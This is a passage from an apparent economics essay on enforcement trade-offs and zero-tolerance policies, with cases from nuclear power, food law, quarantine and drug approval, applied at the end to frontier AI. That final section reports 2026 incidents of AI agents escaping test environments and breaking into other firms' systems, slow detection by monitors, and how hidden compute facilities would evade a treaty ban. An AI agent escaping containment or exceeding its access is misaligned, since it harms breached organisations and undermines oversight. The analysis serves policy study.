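Strict searches also produce false alarms. Suppose a system screens a million acts a year, one of which is a violation, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the lawful ones. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it catches the violation, only about one alarm in 1,000 will be genuine. Investigators who have cleared hundreds of innocent people may be less careful with the next case. A second, independent check that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people would reduce the false alarms to about ten, but it could also clear the violator.

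If each false alarm costs $10,000 to investigate, 1,000 of them cost $10 million, which is trivial compared with a $10 trillion loss. But a false alarm that closes a factory for a week might cost $1 million. Catching more violations also usually means flagging more lawful acts. In the next table, someone attempts one violation a year, and each tenfold cut in the chance of missing it produces ten times as many false alarms.

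| Chance that the system misses the violation | False alarms a year | Expected harm | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1.001 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| 1 in 316 | 31,600 | $31.6 billion | $31.6 billion | $63.2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $110 billion |

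The costs are the same as in the running example, so false alarms alone can produce the formula K/n, even if the police and the equipment are free. At the best setting, the authorities wrongly stop about 31,600 lawful acts a year, or 3 percent of them, to catch one violator. Flagging all million acts would catch every violation, but it would amount to banning the activity and would cost $1 trillion a year.

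A more accurate system improves both safety and freedom. If it produced half as many false alarms at every setting, K would fall to $50 million, and the lowest total would fall from $63.2 billion to $44.7 billion. The authorities would miss one violation every 447 years instead of every 316, while stopping about 22,400 lawful acts a year instead of 31,600.

The IAEA makes the same trade-off when it measures nuclear material. Measurements are never exact, so a plant's records and the inspectors' figures will differ even if nobody has taken anything. The IAEA decides in advance what rate of false alarms it will tolerate, generally about 1 percent. Suppose the error in accounting for a plant's plutonium follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2.7 kg, a third of the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. If inspectors accept false alarms 5 percent of the time, they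 have a 91 percent chance of detecting that 8 kg is missing. That chance falls to 75 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and to 46 percent at 0.1 percent. Reducing both false alarms and missed losses at once requires better measurements.

Courts make similar mistakes, which Stigler counted among the harms of enforcement. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, also counts the fear of wrongful conviction and the loss of useful conduct that people avoid because a court might mistake it for a crime. Heavier penalties make these harms worse.

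In Rasmusen's model, false convictions occur in proportion to the number of crimes, so they would disappear if crime did. He notes that without the assumption that some crime always remains, the best policy might be infinite penalties, which would eliminate both crime and false convictions. Screening, by contrast, produces false alarms from lawful acts. A society with no violations would still have about 1,000 false alarms a year if it kept screening a million acts.

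### Why the best policy can jump

Rasmusen shows that a slight increase in harm can make the best policy much stricter. In his numerical example, when a crime does 15 units of harm, the best penalty is 3.20 and about 66 crimes occur. When the harm increases to 16, the best penalty rises to 21.91 and only about four crimes occur.

The penalty rises all at once because offenders fall mainly into two groups. A small penalty deters casual offenders, but only a very large one deters serious offenders. A medium penalty would increase the cost of false convictions while deterring few additional people. When the harm grows large enough, deterring the serious offenders becomes worthwhile too, and that requires the very large penalty. The total cost to society rises only from 2,096 to 2,125, because the large drop in crime nearly offsets the higher cost of false convictions and careful trials.

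Prison can have a similar effect. A longer sentence costs more per prisoner, but fewer people commit the crime and go to prison. Polinsky and Shavell note that the savings can be large enough to justify a sentence that deters even some people whose gain from the crime would exceed the harm it causes. Enforcement costs can therefore fall as violations become rarer, which the formula K/n rules out.

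The option of a ban also makes the best policy change abruptly. If prevention costs K/n and a ban costs $50 billion a year, the ban becomes the cheaper choice once the harm per violation exceeds $6.25 trillion. At that point, the best rate drops from one violation in 250 years straight to zero. No rate in between is ever best, for much the same reason that, in Barrett's analysis, it is never best to hold smallpox at a very low level forever.

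Two experts who nearly agree about the danger can therefore give opposite advice. If one thinks a violation would cost $6 trillion and the other thinks $7 trillion, the first will recommend policing the activity and the second banning it. The wrong choice is only a small mistake, though. If a violation would cost $6 trillion, a ban costs about $1 billion a year more than policing, and at $7 trillion it costs about $3 billion a year less.

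Large errors in estimating the harm matter much more, and underestimates are worse than overestimates. A government that bans the activity when the true harm is $1 trillion wastes $30 billion a year. A government that tolerates the activity because it believes the harm is $5 trillion, when it is really $100 trillion, bears a total cost of about $470 billion a year instead of the $50 billion a ban would cost. A government that thinks $1 trillion and $100 trillion are equally likely should choose the ban, because the average harm is then $50.5 trillion and even the best policy that allows some violations would cost $142 billion a year.

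## What strict policies have cost in practice

The $50 billion cost of the ban was invented, but governments have imposed real bans or near-bans, and economists have worked out what some of them cost. The best measurements come from nuclear power, because power plants record their output hourly and other sources have to replace the electricity when a reactor closes.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

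In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany, which then had 17 reactors, shut eight within months and the last three in April 2023.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) examined the closure of roughly the first half of Germany's nuclear capacity. The researchers used hourly plant data and machine learning to estimate how the grid would have operated if those reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output. The closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from the added air pollution.

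An earlier version of the study gave a higher figure. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, it valued a life at $7.9 million and put the cost of local pollution alone at $8.7 billion a year, which implies about 1,100 deaths a year. That calculation left out people in neighboring countries who breathe the same smoke, so it probably understates the harm. But the deaths are estimated from pollution levels, and a different assumption about how deadly the particles are would change the total considerably. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions to the phase-out. At 1,100 deaths a year, it would take a little over five years to reach 5,800.

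Kunz and Weigt, in *Germany's nuclear phase out*, compared forecasts with what happened between 2011 and 2013, and found that the phase-out had modest effects on electricity prices and caused no major disturbance to supply. This is compatible with the larger estimates, because most of the cost that Jarvis and his coauthors found was not included in electricity bills.

Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble it before the phase-out. Emissions from fossil fuels at first fell less in the real Germany than in the synthetic one, but the gap had closed by 2023 because renewable power grew faster in the real one. If closing reactors caused that growth, the policy eventually made up its yearly shortfall in emissions cuts. If Germany would have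 built the wind and solar plants anyway, they could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power, and the closures were still causing deaths in 2023.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, defends the phase-out partly on the cost of waste disposal, which it expects to cost Germany around €170 billion by 2100 (*The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power*). But most of that waste existed before 2011, and closing a reactor early avoids only the waste it would still have produced. If the avoided waste was a tenth of the total, the €17 billion saved would equal two to six years of the costs in the Jarvis study.

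The remaining benefit to consider is a lower risk of accidents. The closures were worthwhile if the accidents they prevented would have cost more than €3 billion to €8 billion a year on average. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about €180 billion.

| Cost of one accident | Closures break even at €3 billion a year if they prevent one accident every | Closures break even at €8 billion a year if they prevent one accident every |
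|---|---|---|
| €180 billion | 60 years | 23 years |
| €1 trillion | 330 years | 125 years |
| €10 trillion | 3,300 years | 1,250 years |

By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one accident about every 725 years. The risk of an accident like Fukushima would have to be at least 12 times higher to justify the closures. This supports the study's conclusion that policymakers would think the phase-out worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

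The conclusion is less secure for worse accidents. *Economics Nuclear accidents and Resilient societies* warns that nobody can derive the probability of a nuclear catastrophe from observed frequencies, and two accidents are very little evidence. By the usual statistical test, they are consistent with any rate from one accident in 200 years to one in 6,000 for ten reactors. At one in 200 years, paying €3 billion a year to close the reactors would be worthwhile to prevent an accident costing €1 trillion. If an accident could cost €10 trillion, even the average rate of one in 725 years would justify the closures at either price. But the worldwide record may exaggerate the risk from German reactors, which were safer than Chernobyl's and weren't exposed to tsunamis.

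### Japan after Fukushima

Japan went further than Germany and had no reactors running for nearly two years from September 2013. Utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and electricity became more expensive.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied how those higher electricity prices affected deaths in cold weather. They compared regions of Japan, because prices rose more, by up to 38 percent, in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died when it was very cold. Across Japan's 21 largest cities, the higher prices caused about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28 percent of the population, so if people elsewhere were equally affected, the national toll was about 4,600.

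The paper attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant and cites a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation. It concludes that stopping nuclear power killed more people than the accident did. In the 21 cities alone, the estimated deaths from stopping nuclear power are about equal to those from the accident, so the conclusion depends on the estimate for the rest of the country. Fukushima prefecture's own count of deaths related to the disaster, which includes people displaced by the tsunami, is above 2,300, about half the national estimate of 4,600 deaths from stopping nuclear power.

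Another weakness of the study is that world fuel prices and the exchange rate also affected Japanese electricity bills, and their effects are hard to separate completely from the loss of the reactors. On the other hand, its estimate excludes deaths from the extra air pollution, which were the main cost in Germany. It also excludes summer deaths among people who turned off their air conditioning because the government had asked them to save power. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the government's energy-saving campaigns raised mortality, particularly on very hot days.

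Whether Japan's nuclear shutdown was worthwhile depends heavily on what one counts. The average of about 1,200 deaths a year attributed to the shutdown is nearly as many as the Fukushima accident caused in total, so on deaths alone the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented almost one such accident a year. But an accident also costs around $190 billion, and if that is included and a life is valued at $10 million, preventing one every 17 years would be enough. Japan had had one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, which is not hugely different. However, the Japanese government put the extra cost of replacement fuel at 3.6 trillion yen in one year, roughly $35 billion, and including it raises the requirement to about one accident every four years.

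During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people might have had to leave an area extending as far as Tokyo. If an accident that bad would cost $10 trillion, the shutdown would break even by preventing one about every 210 years.

Unlike Germany, Japan changed its safety rules in 2013 and began restarting reactors in 2015. What people learn during a temporary shutdown can justify it, as with the study in the two-period example. But winter deaths continue while the study is under way, and keeping reactors shut for longer than the inspections require adds to the harm without adding any information.

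### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause in American food law is a much purer example of zero tolerance. Congress passed it in 1958, and it denies approval to any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits.

The ban on carcinogenic additives was easier to apply in 1958, when chemists typically measured residues in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion or less, so they might find a trace of a carcinogen in an additive once considered free of it, even though the food had not changed. Toxicologists had also tested many more chemicals on animals at high doses, so the list of known carcinogens had grown.

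The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to exempt trivial risks. It approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which fell under a matching clause for colors. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the first and one in 9 million for the second. If all 240 million Americans of the time had been exposed to Orange No. 17, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been at most about 0.01. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were tiny but struck down the approvals because Congress had made no exception for tiny risks.

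The clause caused more trouble with pesticides. Residues that became concentrated in processed food counted as additives, so the clause could block a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a National Research Council report, estimated that allowing negligible risks, but applying that standard to every pesticide and every food, would have removed about 98 percent of the cancer risk from the 28 pesticides it examined. A rule that permitted small risks could therefore have made people safer than the zero-risk rule as it operated. After another court refused to allow an exception, Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996 and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them.

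Congress had already made an exception once, for the sweetener saccharin. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning it because large doses gave rats bladder cancer. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters objected. Congress suspended the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Researchers later concluded that saccharin caused the tumors through a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

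The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for Red No. 3 in food because it causes cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans. It had banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990. The law didn't let the FDA weigh the size of the risk, but the agency could still decide when to act, and it took 35 years to extend the ban to food.

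This legal history has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many cancers the clause prevented by keeping dangerous additives off the market or discouraging firms from developing them. It does show that "zero" may not be a fixed target. Legislators who set a zero limit don't fully control how strict it will be, because that depends partly on how small an amount instruments can detect.

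A numerical limit at least lets people compare costs and benefits. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, discusses a proposal to cut the permitted arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of over $200 million a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would lead to more than 100 deaths a year, but the new one might prevent as few as six. The spending could also cause deaths, because making people poorer tends to make them less healthy, though Sunstein stresses that researchers dispute this link. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million, with a careful study suggesting $15 million. At $15 million per death, spending $200 million would lead to about 13 deaths, so the rule might prevent a hundred deaths or cause more than it prevents. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried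 that expensive water would push some households onto private wells with more arsenic in them.

### Australian quarantine

Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015 sets the aim of reducing biosecurity risks "to a very low level, but not to zero", even though invasive species often can't be removed once they have spread. The country has lived with rabbits since the nineteenth century and cane toads since 1935. A government review led by Malcolm Nairn had concluded in 1996 that zero risk was unattainable, because the only way to approach it would be to stop trade and travel.

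To apply the standard, officials rate how likely a year's trade in a product is to bring in a pest or disease that then establishes itself and spreads, and how bad the consequences would be. They allow the import if the combined risk is "very low" or less. In the guidelines they have used for many import decisions, the highest acceptable likelihood falls sharply as the consequences get worse.

| Consequences if the pest spreads | Highest acceptable likelihood |
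|---|---|
| Low | 5 to 30 percent |
| Moderate | 0.1 to 5 percent |
| High | One in a million to 0.1 percent |
| Extreme | Below one in a million |

If a product exceeds the limit, officials look for a treatment, such as fumigation or cooking, that would bring it within the limit. They refuse the import only if they can't find one.

In the running example, harm has to rise a hundredfold to make the best violation rate ten times lower. The Australian limits fall by a factor of 50 from moderate to high consequences, and by another factor of 1,000 from high to extreme. Unless harm increases enormously at each step, these limits are much stricter than the cost-benefit rule with prevention costs of K/n. They are also a rare example of a working government standard that requires odds below one in a million but not zero.

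The standard gives little weight to what restrictions cost consumers. Sallie James and Kym Anderson made this criticism in *On the Need for More Economic Assessment of Quarantine Policies* (1998), using Australia's ban on imported bananas as their example. They compared what shoppers would gain from cheaper fruit with what growers would lose, and found that opening the market could benefit the country even if an imported disease wiped out the domestic industry. Their calculation is a useful corrective for bananas, but it wouldn't apply to a disease that spread to native forests, because imports couldn't replace the forests.

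Trading partners have complained that Australia applies the standard unevenly. When Canada challenged Australia's ban on fresh salmon, the World Trade Organization ruled in 1998 that Australia had no proper risk assessment and was letting in bait herring and ornamental fish that posed at least as great a danger. Strictness on one route may reduce the overall risk very little if another stays open. Australia also judges products separately, so risks that are each very low can add up, as they did with Stefánsson's chemicals.

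Some pests get through. In June 2022 inspectors found the varroa mite, a parasite of honeybees, in hives near the port of Newcastle. Australia had been the last major beekeeping country without it. Authorities destroyed thousands of hives, but in September 2023 gave up on eradication and began helping beekeepers live with the mite. One failure doesn't show that the standard was wrong, since even at very low risk some pests will eventually arrive. Australia can't get back its freedom from the mite, though beekeepers in other countries manage with it.

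### Approving medicines before sale

Drug regulation is the best case for strictness among ordinary policies, because its greatest success is well documented. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects before the company withdrew it in November 1961. American manufacturers had to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed thalidomide, kept asking for better evidence, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. The FDA counted 17 affected births there, mostly to women who had received the drug through trials and samples.

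West Germany had about 5,000 cases. The American population was more than three times as large, so equally heavy use might have injured about 16,000 children. That is a rough guess at how many injuries the precaution prevented.

In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring manufacturers to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Economists have mostly studied the cost of this law. Thalidomide isn't evidence for the 1962 law, since the FDA had already kept the drug off the US market under the safety rules of 1938.

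Sunstein calls "drug lag" the most familiar example of a precaution that deprives people of something that would have saved them. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used data from before the 1962 drug law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without it. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He calculated that the loss to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. But the law probably didn't cause the whole decline, because the number of new drugs fell in other countries too, and thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful even without the law.

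In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner. He estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade and that extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000. The first range is wide because it is hard to estimate how many lives a typical new drug saves. His article appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, which favors less regulation.

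*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) offers a better comparison. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access. To set an upper limit on the harm, they attributed to faster review all 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that were submitted in that period and later withdrawn as unsafe. Even on that assumption, the benefits were at least two and a half times the harm. This shows that the FDA could usefully have worked faster, mostly by employing more people, but not that it should have asked for less evidence.

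Approving drugs on less evidence can also kill people. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death after a heart attack. Doctors had already prescribed the drugs widely when researchers ran a large trial to see whether they helped patients live longer. Patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

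The sensible amount of strictness seems to depend on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how large a chance of approving a useless drug regulators should accept, weighing the harm from bad approvals against the harm from rejecting good drugs. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the calculated limit is between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, which implies that current practice is far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it is between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than current practice.

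### Visible costs and unseen benefits

Researchers can measure the benefit of a precaution when a comparable place goes without it. We know what thalidomide would have done in the United States, for example, because other countries sold it. This method would not work for a catastrophe that ended civilization, because no comparable place or researchers would remain.

A record without catastrophes is poor evidence of whether a rule works or how dangerous violations are. If a strict rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of 30 years without one rises only from 74 to 97 percent. An economist reviewing the policy after those 30 years could measure its costs from government accounts but would have to guess its benefits, and could easily treat them as zero because nobody can measure them.

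People can overlook the costs of precaution as well as its benefits. Nobody can name the Germans who died from coal smoke, any more than the people an averted accident would have killed. Researchers needed a statistical model to find the coal deaths, whereas Fukushima was on television. Sunstein argues that people fear the hazards that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely they are and pay less attention to familiar dangers. Jarvis and his coauthors think such biases probably help explain the phase-out, and want governments to tell people more about the effects of air pollution. Voters may therefore overvalue precaution after a recent disaster, although researchers may undervalue it because its benefits are hidden.

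None of these cases threatened a whole civilization. Fukushima, the most expensive accident among them, cost about 4 percent of Japan's annual output. The findings against strict policies apply to losses of that size, and the German finding reverses if an accident could cost €10 trillion. But strict policies may also cost more when the possible losses are larger. The reactors that Germany closed first had supplied roughly a tenth of its electricity, and coal plants and imports from neighboring countries could replace that supply. A society that gave up a technology with no substitute would probably lose much more than €8 billion a year.

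## What the argument implies for advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop. The companies often run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. During tests in 2026, several developers' agents got into other organizations' systems without permission. Each episode was a violation, but none came close to a $10 trillion loss, so they give some evidence about the violation rate, n, and much less about the catastrophe chance, q.

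### What the 2026 incidents show

In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over this in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to the tests, but had not affected other public models or datasets.

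There have been other cases. Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident of this kind in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten test runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

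Incident counts vary by source. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents when California sued, but the state says in its complaint that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested that claim, and IBTimes UK points out that it doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

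If each violation has the same chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of k violations without one is (1 − q)ᵏ. The table gives the largest q for which this chance is at least 5 percent.

| Violations without a catastrophe | Largest q consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 27 | 1 in 10 |
| 80 | 1 in 27 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

Eighty incidents without a catastrophe are weak evidence that q, the chance that an incident leads to a catastrophe, is very small. The chance of such a record is 45 percent if q is one in 100, 92 percent if q is one in 1,000, and almost 100 percent if q is one in a million. The longer count would be more informative if every incident in it could have led to a catastrophe, but many were presumably minor.

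The calculation also assumes that q stays the same, although models are becoming more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). That would be a few times the cost of Fukushima, and the world could recover from it. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear an irreversible loss of control. The July attack is weak evidence about either danger. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for material that would help them pass a test, and that aim did not require wider damage.

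The incidents are better evidence about detection. The July attack ended on the 13th, and OpenAI took days to learn of it. By one account, the company noticed unusual activity on the 19th and connected it with the attack; by California's, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring caught an agent within minutes, but according to the complaint the training run continued for two more hours before anyone stopped it. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). So the published counts are probably too low.

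Nobody chose this violation rate, but we can calculate what would justify it. Suppose one developer's 80 incidents all fell within a year. With prevention costs of K/n and K = $100 million, 80 a year is the best rate only if q is about one in 640 million. AI may be much harder to control than the running example assumes, but even if K were 1,000 times larger, q would have to be about one in 640,000, and the record contains no evidence that it is that low.

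### Fines, lawsuits and insurance

An AI agent can't be fined or imprisoned, so penalties have to fall on the developer, which decides how well to isolate and monitor its tests. The European Union has the clearest powers over developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

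For a firm with $50 billion of turnover, the largest fine is $1.5 billion, or 0.015 percent of a $10 trillion loss. If the firm is certain to pay, the fine covers the expected harm from a violation as long as q, the probability that the violation causes that loss, is below about one in 6,700. If the authorities catch only one violation in ten, q has to be below one in 67,000.

The fine only has to exceed what the firm gains from the violation, as with other sanctions that have an upper limit. A fine of three percent of turnover is 11 days of sales. If the authorities catch one violation in ten, the expected fine is about one day of sales. A developer that could launch a product a month earlier by skipping a safety check might well find the fine worth paying.

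The law may also not cover the dangerous act. A Commission official said that the AI Act's rules wouldn't apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A developer that runs an unsafe test and gets lucky would then owe no fine. The fine would be closer to a harm-based sanction than an act-based one, although an act-based sanction is better suited to cases where most violations do no harm. The Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic for December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked for information.

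California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state's more important demands are that a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

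Insurers might supervise developers more closely than governments do, but insured firms also have less reason to be careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes firms safer only if they would otherwise take too little care and the insurer is able and willing to correct this. The insurer can do so by inspecting firms, charging more for bad practice or refusing to cover them.

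Trout sees several problems in frontier AI that insurers could help correct. Developers couldn't pay for the worst accidents, they are racing for market share, and their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish. Many founders are also overconfident. But he doesn't expect the market to fix these problems on its own, because insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He proposes that governments require insurance specifically for catastrophic risks. The requirement would be designed to lead to one specialized insurer for the few major developers, preferably owned jointly by those developers. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

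Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it didn't fund the research. His proposal is also limited by how much any insurer can pay. A jointly owned insurer with $20 billion would cover only 0.2 percent of a $10 trillion loss. The best reason to try the proposal is that the insurer would still want to prevent $20 billion accidents, and the same locks and monitoring would probably make larger ones less likely.

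### Risk thresholds, pauses and prohibitions

Developers mostly manage these dangers with thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks models by capability, and a higher rank requires stronger safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had used that rating. Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model with stricter safeguards. Both were also rated Critical.

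This is a policy of tolerated risk. The rating describes a model's abilities but doesn't specify an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, whereas Australian quarantine officials at least specify one. Strictness has drawbacks here too. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards for the November models restrict some legitimate security research, and that people who defend computer systems were still using earlier versions through its special program.

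OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September 20 incident. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that during the second pause, the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1. That pause had option value because OpenAI learned from it. But METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, said they had not verified the fixes for those weaknesses.

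A developer's promise to pause is harder to keep when rivals don't make the same promise. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A pause by one developer may not reduce the risk. Suppose three developers each cause one violation a decade. If one stops, the total falls by a third. But if the other two rush to take its customers and each cause 50% more violations, the total returns to three a decade. Every developer can make this argument, however, and if all of them accept it, none will ever pause. It is therefore a stronger argument for a rule that binds all developers than for having no rule.

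One such rule would require permission before each large training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The company hopes these documents will one day resemble the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that this will be difficult. If developers also judged the documents, they would be giving themselves permission to train.

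National laws contain few absolute bans on model capabilities. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, but permits very capable models subject to duties. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were legally binding. Prohibitions addressed how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

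They also found that the rules on reporting incidents did not require people to report near misses and gave them no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. The lack of a duty to report near misses is serious because near misses are almost the only safe evidence about q.

Some legal scholars favor regulating uses of AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that one model can be used for children's stories, hiring and legal drafting, which carry different risks. Rules for the model itself tend to rely on easily measured things, such as computing power, that are often poor guides to harm. This argument is persuasive for hiring but less so for the 2026 incidents, which happened during tests, before anyone had put the models to a use that a regulator could examine.

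### Where an international ban would fail

Several proposed treaties would instead set limits based on computing power, because dangerous models need a great deal of it. Four of them would ban training any model above a set limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists these limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ total operations. Even people who favor a ban therefore disagree by a factor of 1,000 about where it should start. The lowest limit is a hundredth of the amount that California uses to define a frontier model.

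Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether anyone could enforce such a limit. Inspectors would have to stop monitored facilities from breaking it, keep new chips out of unmonitored facilities, and find existing hidden ones. Each task has an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing power below which a policy stops working.

They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a facility they control, and a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. Finding hidden facilities fails first, at facilities with about 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) or the equivalent. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping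 container. One satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level.

The number of places to search grows at the same time. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Finding one hidden site with 90 percent confidence takes about 1,190 random inspections if there are 1,325 sites and 27,000 if there are 30,000.

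We can combine these figures with the proposed limits. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, breaking the limits takes this long:

| Limit on training (operations) | With 10,000 hidden chips | With 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 79 years |

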